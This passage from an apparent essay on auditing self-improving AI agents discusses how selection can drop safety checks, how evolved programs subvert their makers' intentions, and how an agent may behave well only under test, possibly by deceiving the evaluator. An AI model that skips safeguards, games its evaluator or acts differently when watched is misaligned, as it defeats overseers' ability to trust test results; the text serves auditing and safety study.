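An unscored trait can still affect the score indirectly. An agent that skips a safety check may finish more tasks before the time limit, so selection can favour skipping the check even if no test measures it. The auditor can test for this by restoring the check in the agent that lost it (step 2). If the score doesn't change, selection probably didn't favour the loss, and the auditor should consider hitchhiking, chance or the language model's tendencies.

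Useful traits can disappear without any selection against them. If each edit has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard that the evaluator ignores, the safeguard has a 45% chance of surviving 40 edits. Zhang and colleagues warn that a search could amplify unwanted behaviour over many generations if the benchmark leaves out qualities such as safety. Losing a safeguard this way is a milder version of the same risk, and it can happen even if bad behaviour is never rewarded.

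Unscored traits can be desirable too. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent only on Python tasks and then tested it on other programming languages. On those languages, it did much better than the seed and about as well as an agent evolved on all the languages. In Sober's terms, there was selection of the ability to work in other languages, because it came with whatever improved the agent's Python, but no selection for it. Because only Python was scored, the search could have favoured an agent that lost this ability but did slightly better on Python.

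People who evolve programs have many stories of results that the evaluator allowed but nobody intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection that Lehman and colleagues assembled from researchers' first-hand accounts, includes programs that subverted their makers' intentions and programs that exposed unknown bugs. These accounts are good evidence that such things happen in many kinds of system, but they can't show how often, because researchers remember and submit the surprising cases. Most also come from people who happened to notice something odd, so the collection would miss a trait that never looked odd.

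Traits that appear only outside the test conditions are the hardest to find. If a behaviour never occurred during evaluation, it can't have affected any score. It may come from a part that selection favoured for another reason, as did the errors that Beer's agent made with objects of untested widths. It may also come from the base model, or from code that no test ran. By Sober's definition, the behaviour can't be an adaptation for anything it does outside the test conditions, however purposeful it looks.

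When an agent behaves well in every test but badly elsewhere, the search may have favoured a narrow fix that works on the test tasks, without influencing behaviour on other tasks. The same pattern could also come from a strategy for deceiving the evaluator. To tell whether the agent responds to signs of being tested, the auditor has to vary those signs while keeping the task the same. Running more random tests is an inefficient substitute. If the bad behaviour appears in one situation in a thousand, the auditor would need about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
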